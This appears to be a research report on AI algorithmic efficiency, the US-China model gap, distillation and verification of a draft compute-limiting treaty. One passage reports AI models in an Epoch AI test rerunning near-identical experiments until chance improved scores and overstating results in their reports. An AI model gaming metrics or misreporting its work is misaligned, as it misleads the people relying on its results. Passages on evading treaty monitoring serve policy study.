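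The individual factors are guesses, but the total is a useful limit. Excluding the hardware factor, the gain is 100-fold in seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year. According to the post, some gains can't continue indefinitely. For example, a developer who already gets 40% of a chip's peak speed can improve on that by a factor of 2.5 at most.

Export controls do little to slow gains from public data. Any developer can download a better collection of text and get more out of every chip it already owns. Data that companies buy from experts or create themselves spreads less easily.

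### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

The usual definition of r assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computing on small and large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that this is wrong for the most important improvements.

Researchers began with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's leading language models, and replaced its newer components with older ones. Most of the newer components had reduced the computing power needed by less than half. The gains also overlapped, so all the changes together, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, produced a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains. The total stayed below 100-fold even when the researchers included published estimates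 for better data and other changes they had not tested. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

The team then trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, from 7.9-fold at one level of accuracy to 29-fold at a higher one. Extending this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the size they used to represent notable models of 2023, gives

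total gain = 352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divide computing power between a larger model and more training text, accounts for a factor of 3.7. All the other improvements together account for a factor of only 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes make up 88% of the gain.

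Small users may therefore have gained much less from better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain for someone training with 10^16 operations, less than the improvement in hardware. A university group could adopt the same methods as a leading company and reduce its computing by a much smaller proportion.

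The exact numbers are uncertain. Ho notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the calculation extends the trend by about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out changes in data, post-training and any developments since 2023. But the basic finding is plausible, because developers have often seen methods work at one scale and fail at another.

A cluster of 1,000 H100s is large enough to benefit fully from the Transformer, since in 90 days it can perform more than 200 times as many operations as the 2023 training run in the calculation. But its owner can't expect the gain to keep growing if the cluster stays the same size. Part of the measured progress before 2023 came from using the same few inventions in ever larger training runs. A developer with a fixed number of chips would miss that part, and could improve more slowly than threefold a year.

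The switch from LSTMs to Transformers can't explain the high rates found by Scher and by Mertens and colleagues, because their data begin in late 2022 or 2023, when language models were already Transformers. Post-training, distillation, better data and benchmark targeting are more likely causes, and a developer with a fixed cluster can use all of them.

### The price of running a model

Prices for using AI models are much easier to observe than the computing power used to train them, but they also depend on hardware costs and profit margins. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these influences in *The Price of Progress*. They combined archived prices from April 2024 to October 2025 with records of how much text each model reads and writes during a benchmark. For GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, they had 138 prices for 93 models. They kept only models that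 no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, then estimated how the price of a fixed score changed over time.

One study found that the price of a given AI ability fell by a factor of five to ten each year. To remove the effect of competition, it looked separately at open-weight models, which should have thin profit margins because any company can download them and offer them to customers. After dividing by the fall in hardware prices, it attributed the remaining improvement, about threefold a year, to better methods.

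*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that the price of open-weight models on GPQA Diamond fell about 4.2-fold a year, with a factor of 1.3 from better hardware and 3.22 from better methods. With Epoch AI's more recent hardware estimate of 1.49, the factor for methods would be 2.8. It could be lower still, because new chips can improve more at running models than their raw speed suggests, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief*.

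Prices also fell at very different rates for different levels of ability. They fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models on GPQA Diamond, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest-scoring group. *The Price of Progress* suggests that developers of more capable models may use distillation and mixture-of-experts designs more.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) gives a newer, higher estimate. It found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. This fall partly reflects cheaper hardware and competition, so it isn't an estimate of r. OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question less than 18 months later. That is a fall of more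 than 80-fold a year, far above Roodman's average.

Falling prices for using models weaken control over chips in a different way from cheaper training, because a fixed number of chips can run more copies of an existing model each year. But a model that needs little computing power to run may have needed a lot to train. Patel and Han report that developers train some leading models on up to 100 times as much text as would be best if only training mattered, so that a smaller model can do the job. The price of using a model is therefore a poor guide to how many chips a developer would need to build it.

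### When 1,000 chips could match a run of 10^26 operations

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If 1,000 of them run for 90 days at 40% of that speed, they perform

1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^24 operations

Such a cluster draws only about 1.25 megawatts before cooling, and its 1,000 chips would cost $25 million at $25,000 each. To reach an ability that takes 10^26 operations today, its owner needs methods 32 times as efficient as today's. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, that will take ln 32 ÷ ln r years.

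| Yearly factor r | Basis | Years until a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | Patel and Han's small-scale experiments | 7.7 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, pre-training only | 3.2 |
| 10 | Ho's best guess for all training | 1.5 |
| 20 | Scher's forecast for catching up | 1.2 |
| 60 | Scher's weighted average | 0.85 |

If the developer can train in 8-bit arithmetic, the cluster performs twice as many operations, so the developer needs only a 16-fold efficiency gain. That shortens the wait to 2.5 years if efficiency improves threefold a year, or 11 months if it improves 20-fold a year.

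The most suitable rate depends on whether other models already have the ability. If they do, a developer can use published methods, learn from those models' outputs and avoid approaches that failed. A rate of 10- to 20-fold a year then seems reasonable, and the wait is little more than a year. If no model has the ability yet, the developer has no stronger model to learn from, and threefold a year, or even less, is a better guide.

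These rates also can't safely be projected very far into the future. If the computing needed fell 20-fold every year, 10^26 operations would shrink to about 10 trillion in ten years, which an H100 could perform in a fraction of a second. Progress must slow well before that, but nobody knows where the limit is. *The Closing Window* (2026), which uses rates of 3- to 60-fold, warns that controlling AI through computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

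### Whether AI will speed up the research

These rates come mostly from work by human researchers. If AI systems could do the research themselves, r might rise sharply. Doubling the pace of discovery would square the yearly factor, so 3 would become 9 and a 32-fold gain would take 1.6 years instead of 3.2.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a direct test by Epoch AI. Epoch asked two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to each invent a post-training method that improved on a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. The standard for comparison was a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither AI model had seen.

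After the researchers adjusted for its slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by reusing older ideas. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their reports overstated the results. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on the paper but didn't match its results either, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

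The test covers only one research problem, and AI does better when it has a clear score to improve and can try many quick experiments. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable 5 beat the previous best result on a task to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had models compete to shorten the training of a small language model. The models' results differed greatly, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

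Models' abilities relevant to AI research are also improving quickly and becoming harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' report for the evaluator METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). There are signs of this inside companies too. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that on the software project behind OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the share of working days on which contributors completed very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2% to 8% in a year.

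AI could raise r without inventing new algorithms. Much of the past gain came from better data, and improving data often means testing many ways of filtering text. Current models are much better suited to that than to original research. No published estimate of r for training covers 2026, so the figures would not show any acceleration this year.

A shortage of computing power could still slow automated research, because researchers need chips for their experiments and some improvements work only in large training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the second problem with a deliberately extreme model. Ability equals T × A, where T is training computing power and A is the quality of the algorithms, until A reaches T. Ability then stays at T², and better algorithms don't help until the developer gets more chips. If real progress were even partly like this,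 limits on chips would also slow the discovery of ways to do without them. But the paper also notes that AI confined to a fixed cluster might develop methods designed for small training runs.

There may be other limits. Epoch AI argues that millions of automated researchers could be hard to coordinate because some work has to happen in sequence. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of training data would slow the acceleration but not stop it.

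Progress would keep accelerating by itself if doubling total research effort more than doubled efficiency, because each round of improvement would make the next one faster. Ho reports that published estimates fall on both sides of this threshold. Most assume threefold progress a year, and a higher rate would make acceleration more likely. But they also credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs, and correcting for this would make acceleration less likely. Ho expects the shortage of computing power to prevent runaway acceleration, but gives about a 15% chance that automated research would bring something like a 100,000-fold gain within a year. That gain would reduce a training run of 10^26 operations to 10^21, which 1,000 H100s could complete in about 40 minutes.

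## Whether efficiency gains help those behind more than those ahead

Better methods let developers with few chips build models that once required a very large cluster, but they also let developers with many chips build more capable models than before. Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones, and their best models are now about four to seven months behind. The lag has shrunk since 2025, and people disagree about how much of that comes from copying American models.

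### The access effect and the performance effect

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given ability costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more ability over time. This also applies to the largest budgets, so the developers with the most computing power usually reach new abilities first.

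Suppose a leader trains its models with 10^26 operations and a follower with 10^25. Both use the same methods, which improve so that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. The table shows how many operations each developer would have needed to get the same result with today's methods.

| Years from now | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
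| 2.1 | 10^27 | 10^26 |
| 4.2 | 10^28 | 10^27 |

The leader keeps its tenfold advantage throughout. But both developers eventually pass any fixed level, and an ability that takes 10^27 operations today comes within the follower's reach 2.1 years after the leader's. In general,

delay = ln R ÷ ln r

where R is the leader's advantage in computing power and r is the yearly efficiency gain. If r were 10 instead of 3, the follower would be only one year behind, with the same tenfold disadvantage in chips. A lag measured in months can therefore shrink just because the whole field is moving faster.

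The example assumes constant budgets, shared methods and developers who use only models they have trained themselves, and Pilz and colleagues drop each assumption in turn. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others have. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Leading companies also publish less about their methods than they used to. Both changes widen the gap, but it narrows when a leader publishes a model's parameters or when a task has a performance ceiling. Software has recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so leaders have almost no room to improve and everyone else can catch up.

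### What DeepSeek's V3 and R1 showed

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model, the following month. The company's technical report put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, and many people took this as the full price of a leading model. The figure covered only chip time for the final training run, at an assumed rental price, and left out earlier experiments and salaries. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, also call the figure misleading because it omits the true cost of data that they say DeepSeek extracted from American models (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026).

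DeepSeek's V3 was efficient, but not far ahead of the general trend. Epoch AI estimates that it took 3.4 × 10^24 operations to train, about a sixth as many as GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier. If the computing power needed to match GPT-4 had fallen threefold a year, it would have been about a seventh of the original by then. V3 also scored higher than GPT-4, so DeepSeek did somewhat better than the threefold rate.

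R1's success owed a lot to DeepSeek's speed. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the company switched to reasoning models very quickly and released one before many American companies did.

DeepSeek's more recent V4 Pro has a modest cost advantage over GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. In an evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with its cost ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. These are prices to users, so they may reflect different profit margins as well as efficiency.

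### The gap in late 2026

Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro overtook Chinese rivals from Xiaomi and DeepSeek, as well as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. American companies soon released stronger models. By early December, K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed models, whose parameters are not public, by 11 to 12 points, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026).

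The gap in months depends on how it is measured, because a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an older American one. Counting from the next stronger American model makes the gap look too short, and counting from the next weaker one makes it look too long. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit a trend line to each country's models and compare the lines.

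The newest measurement, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests how well models carry out cyberattacks. CAISI's evaluation and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, both cover a wider range of tasks.

| Source | Period | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and US models | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
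| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 on average |
| AISI | Most of 2025 | Open-weight and closed models, cyberattacks only | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyberattacks only | 4 to 7 |

The best open-weight models in 2026 have mostly been Chinese, so their lag behind the frontier is a reasonable guide to China's. In December, AISI judged that the gap had stayed roughly the same since July. On three simulated networks, K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which was released four months earlier. Neither model completed the hardest test.

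CAISI found a longer gap partly because it used tests that DeepSeek could not have prepared for. It treated 35 models like students sitting an exam made up of 16 benchmarks. The chance that a model solves a task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI chose the values that best fitted all the results, and V4 Pro came out level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek itself had reported, V4 Pro seemed only about two months behind. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance, and some of them were not public. On one private programming test, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a well-known mathematics test, they scored 97% and 100%.

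Differences in scores can make the performance gap between the US and China look tiny. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3%. CAISI's results would support a gap of 3 points or 34, depending on the test.

The lag in months has also shrunk faster than the difference in ability. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the last two years of its data as in the two years before, so each month of lag now means a larger difference in ability. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led Alibaba's Qwen3-Max by about nine points. In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed by an average of eight points.

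Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best American models in tests of front-end coding (programming the part of a website that users see). Interconnects put the remaining gap at three to five months. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought it was at least four months and probably six, because K3 was likely to do better on benchmarks than in practical work. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on copying. No measurement has shown such a widening so far.

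Even a short lag gives governments and companies some time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues suggest the leaders could use their stronger models to find and fix software weaknesses before others can exploit them. This would work less well in biotechnology, where defence may be much harder than attack.

### Keeping up with fewer chips

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. The founder of MiniMax called computing power the main constraint on the company's new model, and a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that limited computing power makes it attractive to reuse the answers of American models. DW (2026) reports that the chip controls led Chinese companies to focus on open models that are "good enough".

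Epoch AI's estimates of training computing power allow a rough test of whether efficiency alone could explain how well they have kept up. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, took about 4.2 × 10^24 operations. GPT-5, released that August, took about 16 times as many, though Epoch AI calls that estimate speculative. If both sides also increase their training runs by a factor of g each year, then

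delay = ln R ÷ ln(r × g)

With the computing power used in training runs growing fivefold a year, a follower with one-sixteenth of the leader's computing power would be about 12 months behind if efficiency improves threefold a year, and eight or nine months behind if it improves tenfold. Epoch AI measured an average lag of seven months.

But several leading Chinese training runs hardly grew in 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking used only about a quarter more computing power than V3 a year earlier, although Qwen3-Max may have used over four times as much as V3. Chinese developers should have fallen further behind if they had relied only on methods everyone shared. They didn't, which suggests they had some additional help, but the evidence is weak because American developers also differ greatly in efficiency. xAI's Grok 4 used an estimated 100 times as much computing power as an Alibaba model released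 the same month and scored only two points higher.

### What distillation copies

Distillation could be part of that additional help. A developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the best answers and trains its own "student" model to produce similar ones. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne.

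In distillation, a teacher model's answers can teach a student model how to approach certain kinds of problem, write code or use tools. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are particularly useful because the student can learn the intermediate steps. The student does not get the teacher's parameters, and it learns little about subjects the developer never asked the teacher about. The developer still needs computing power to train the student and, for a strong result, a good model to start with. AsiaOne reports that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities.

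Kimi K3's uneven results are consistent with this. It came first in a front-end coding ranking but solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics benchmark (The Decoder, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*). British and American government testers also found it well behind the newest American models at cyberattacks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. But developers who train everything themselves also produce uneven models, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that Moonshot used distillation.

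Distillation helps followers more than leaders, because a leader can use it to make cheaper versions of its own models but has no stronger model to learn new abilities from. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. However, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) also describes borrowing in the other direction, with prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models.

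### How much of the narrowing distillation explains

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly got around regional restrictions through resellers known as "transfer stations", and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and advised American companies to detect suspicious accounts, share information about them and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive.

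The agencies' dates aren't entirely consistent. They allege that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on data it took from American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of those models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have used those two for later versions. The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 had been available for less than seven weeks when K3 came out, so Moonshot could probably have used it only in the last stages of training.

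US officials had already raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, AsiaOne reports. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' output to build competing models.

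A US official familiar with the talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The public evidence fits their view better. K3 scored higher in front-end coding than Fable 5, one of the models it was allegedly distilled from, which would be hard to achieve by imitation alone. Interconnects attributes K3's strength to larger-scale work on data, algorithms and model design, and thezvi calls the model only "somewhat distilled". The most direct way to measure distillation's effect would be to compare similar models trained with and without answers from American models, but neither side has published such a comparison.

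If the US official is right, blocking distillation should widen the gap within a few model generations. If distillation is a smaller factor, blocking it would delay Chinese developers only slightly.

### Why efficiency has not reduced demand for chips

The world has so far used more AI chips, though it could in principle manage with fewer if each task needs less computing power. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If better methods also cut the computing power needed for a given task threefold a year, the chips sold each quarter can do about 7.5 times as much work as those sold a year earlier.

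Part of the explanation is that people use AI more when it becomes cheaper. If the price of a task falls to a third and people buy more than three times as many tasks, they use more computing power in total. Lower prices make AI worthwhile for jobs that previously cost too much, such as checking every document in an archive instead of a sample.

Models also do more work for each answer. A reasoning model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it replies, and a model acting as an agent repeatedly reads files, runs programs and corrects its mistakes. Even an efficient model can therefore use a lot of computing power. According to thezvi, Moonshot ran all of K3's benchmarks at maximum effort, which typically takes many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol use in similar tests.

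Developers now also rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The developer pays for every attempt, including the failures. Epoch AI notes that the faster progress since 2024 roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that these two changes caused the faster progress, but it gives developers a strong reason to spend more on both.

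Leading developers have mostly used their savings from efficiency gains to build better models instead of buying fewer chips. Pilz and colleagues report that AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, a period when the cost of reaching a given result was falling quickly. Demand could level off if further improvements in ability stopped being useful or customers stopped paying for them. There was little sign of that in China in autumn 2026, when Huawei was raising its prices and still could not make enough chips.

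## What each channel does to the enforcement of an agreement, and how soon

No treaty limits how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI model, but researchers have drafted some. The harm a leak does depends heavily on the treaty's terms.

### A draft agreement led by the United States and China

An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would have imposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with provisions partly modelled on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Two years later, the technical governance team at MIRI published a long draft with specific numbers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its purpose would be to stop anyone from building superintelligence,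 meaning AI far better than people at all mental work, until it is safe to do so. The main limits are these:

- Members ban training runs above 10^24 operations.
- They also ban further training of existing models above 10^23 operations.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need the approval of American and Chinese inspectors.
- Any cluster larger than 16 H100e must be in a declared facility under monitoring.

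Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the last rule would affect few private individuals. Running at half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, ten weeks to perform 10^23 and two years to perform 10^24. An unmonitored cluster could therefore reach 10^23 operations in ten weeks and break the rule on existing models. Scher and colleagues accept that the limit on clusters might have to fall, for example to 8 H100e.

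The limit of 10^24 operations is less than a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model, and because better methods would raise what the permitted runs could achieve. Efficiency gains have already used up some of that margin. If efficiency improved threefold in the year after they published the draft, a run of 10^24 operations can now achieve about as much as one of 3 × 10^24 could then, and if it improved 20-fold, about as much as one of 2 × 10^25.

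Under the draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to countries that refuse to join, which gives governments a reason to sign. The restrictions are not aimed at China, which would share the governing council with the United States. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the US nor the Chinese government is yet worried enough to accept such an agreement.

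### How members would check on one another

Each member would have 120 days to send a joint technical body a register of its clusters, listing the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. The member would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction, so that nobody could hide working chips by reporting them as scrap.

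Members would compare these declarations with factory and sales records, and use satellites and electricity data to look for undeclared sites. This works much better for large clusters than for small ones. The table combines Scher and colleagues' judgements with the power that H100s would draw, excluding cooling.

| Cluster size | Power | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 125 MW | Very good |
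| 10,000 H100e | 12.5 MW | Probably good |
| 1,000 H100e | 1.25 MW | Unclear |
| Under 100 H100e | Under 0.125 MW | Possibly poor |

Below about 1,000 H100e, investigators would depend more on sales records, police powers and informants. The draft would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum abroad.

A member that suspected an undeclared site could request a challenge inspection, and the host country would have 24 hours to grant access. Each country would receive at most 20 such inspections a year. But the governing council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block inspections on its own territory. A refusal would be suspicious but would not prove a violation.

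Inspectors must also find out what declared chips are doing. They could be stationed at the site, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could restrict a cluster to running finished models. Scher and colleagues think security features built into the chips could eventually replace much of this, but that good ones are two to five years away.

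### The stock that nobody has counted

A register starts from what members declare, and smuggled chips have false records or none. By the end of 2025 smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100e into China, according to Epoch AI's central estimate. This is only about 3% of the world's AI computing power, but Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. At 40% of their 16-bit peak speed for 90 days, these chips could perform

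660,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2 × 10^27 operations

One twentieth of the stock, or 33,000 H100e, could perform a run of about 10^26 operations. If the stock is at the low end of Epoch AI's range, the same run would take about a ninth of it. A run of 10^24 operations, the limit in MIRI's draft, would take only about 330 H100e.

Training a leading model may not even take 10^26 operations. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took far less, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A ban on runs above 10^26 operations would therefore have allowed most of these models. But the figures cover only the models' training, and a secret project would also need chips for its experiments.

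To use one twentieth of the smuggled stock for a single run, someone would have to gather the chips in one place. That share is 33,000 H100e, or about 23,000 chips, since smuggled chips average about 1.4 H100e each. If each owner had bought 300, nearly 80 owners would have to take part. They paid high prices for the chips and presumably use them, so the organiser would have to pay them well or force them. The organiser would then need a site with about 40 megawatts of power, not counting cooling, as well as fast connections and engineers who could make different chip models work together. Many people would be involved, and any of them might reveal the project.

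The Chinese government could gather smuggled chips at one site far more easily than a company could, because it can requisition chips and restrict access to the site. Smuggled chips therefore threaten an agreement more if China's leaders intend to cheat than if they are trying to enforce it.

Nobody has published an estimate of how the smuggled chips are distributed. If no owner has more than 1,000 H100e, the largest holding would have to grow 33-fold to support a 90-day run of 10^26 operations. But if all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips went to one buyer, that buyer has more than three times what the run requires.

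Waiting for the chips to wear out would not solve the problem. If a fifth of them failed each year and no new ones arrived, but efficiency tripled yearly, the remaining chips could still do about 2.4 times as much as the year before.

Smuggling also weakens denial, since it may have supplied a third of China's AI computing power. It probably weakens bargaining pressure less, because smuggled chips are expensive and their supply is unreliable, so Chinese companies would still gain a lot from legal access.

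### Training spread over many sites

Owners could also leave their chips where they are and train one model across many sites. Each site would draw less power and look more ordinary, so satellite images and electricity data would be less useful for finding it. But there would be more sites to discover and more people who knew about them, and the sites would have to exchange data throughout the run. Slow connections would also make the training less efficient.

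If inspectors have the same independent chance p of finding each of n sites, their chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For illustration, if a run used 33 sites and inspectors had an independent 5% chance of finding each, they would have an 82% chance of finding at least one. Dividing a run among more sites reduces the risk of discovery only if the chance of finding each site falls faster than the number of sites grows. In practice the chances are linked. Investigators who find one site can follow its suppliers, staff and network connections to others, but a method that fails at one site may fail at all of them.

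MIRI's draft treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are, so dividing a cluster among several buildings wouldn't exempt it from registration. The draft would also ban research into training methods designed for use outside monitored facilities. These rules make clear what is illegal, but members would still need good intelligence to discover violations.

### Factories that inspectors could watch

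China's own chip production weakens denial the most. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is under 4% of Nvidia's, which is too little for China to match the American companies, but it gives China a supply that Washington can't cut off directly. On paper, Huawei would make 33,000 H100 equivalents in only about two weeks. Domestic production also weakens bargaining pressure by giving Chinese buyers an alternative, even if it is a poor one.

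Domestic production could be fairly easy to verify if China consented. SMIC makes nearly all of the country's advanced processors, and CXMT and XMC are its only significant makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would follow processors and memory from production through testing, packaging and assembly to a declared data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

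This kind of monitoring has precedents. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories for 13 years and weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile. AI chips are much smaller, so inspectors would need to count them inside the factory. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, could not easily join an agreement as a state, so Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which it already accepts international nuclear inspections.

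The inspectors' job would be harder in China, where the number of advanced factories is growing. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to recognise AI chips partly by their HBM, but half of the chips Huawei is making in 2026 apparently contain none. Inspectors could still tell the processors apart by size, since each Ascend 950 die covers about three times the area of a phone processor. They would have to count accurately, because missing 4% of Huawei's output for a year would leave enough chips for a run of 10^26 operations. Finding chips made before monitoring began would require a separate effort.

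Without China's consent, its chip production would add to the uncounted stock. Analysts can estimate output from outside, but their figures for SMIC's 7 nm capacity differ by more than a factor of two, so they are far too imprecise to reveal a few weeks of missing production.

### What a change of policy can reverse

Licensed sales and rentals are the easiest channels to close, as the events of November 2026 showed. But closing them can't recover chips already in China or undo the training of models on rented chips, and Beijing could still let in any H200s in Hong Kong that Chinese customers already own.

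Licensed sales and chip rentals do much less harm to verification than smuggling does. A licensed seller knows what it shipped and to whom, and a government could make declaration and regular inspection a condition of each licence. A rented chip stays in a building that the host country can inspect, though the real customer may be harder to identify.

Licensed sales can even give a government more bargaining power, because it can threaten to stop them. The threat works only if the other side wants the chips, and Beijing has refused to allow imports of the H200 in large numbers. The threat works better against data centre operators in Southeast Asia.

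Members of a broad agreement could keep renting computing power to outsiders after it came into force. Under MIRI's draft, non-member countries could use monitored chips in member countries, and members could ban this later if it became a problem.

### How quickly the necessary cluster shrinks

Efficiency gains reduce the number of chips a violator needs. In December 2026, reaching an ability that takes 10^26 operations requires about 33,000 H100s running for 90 days. The table shows when the required cluster would fall below each of three sizes, depending on how fast the necessary computing power shrinks.

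| Yearly efficiency gain | Below 10,000 H100s | Below 1,000 H100s | Below 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Mid-2029 | Late 2034 | Late 2039 |
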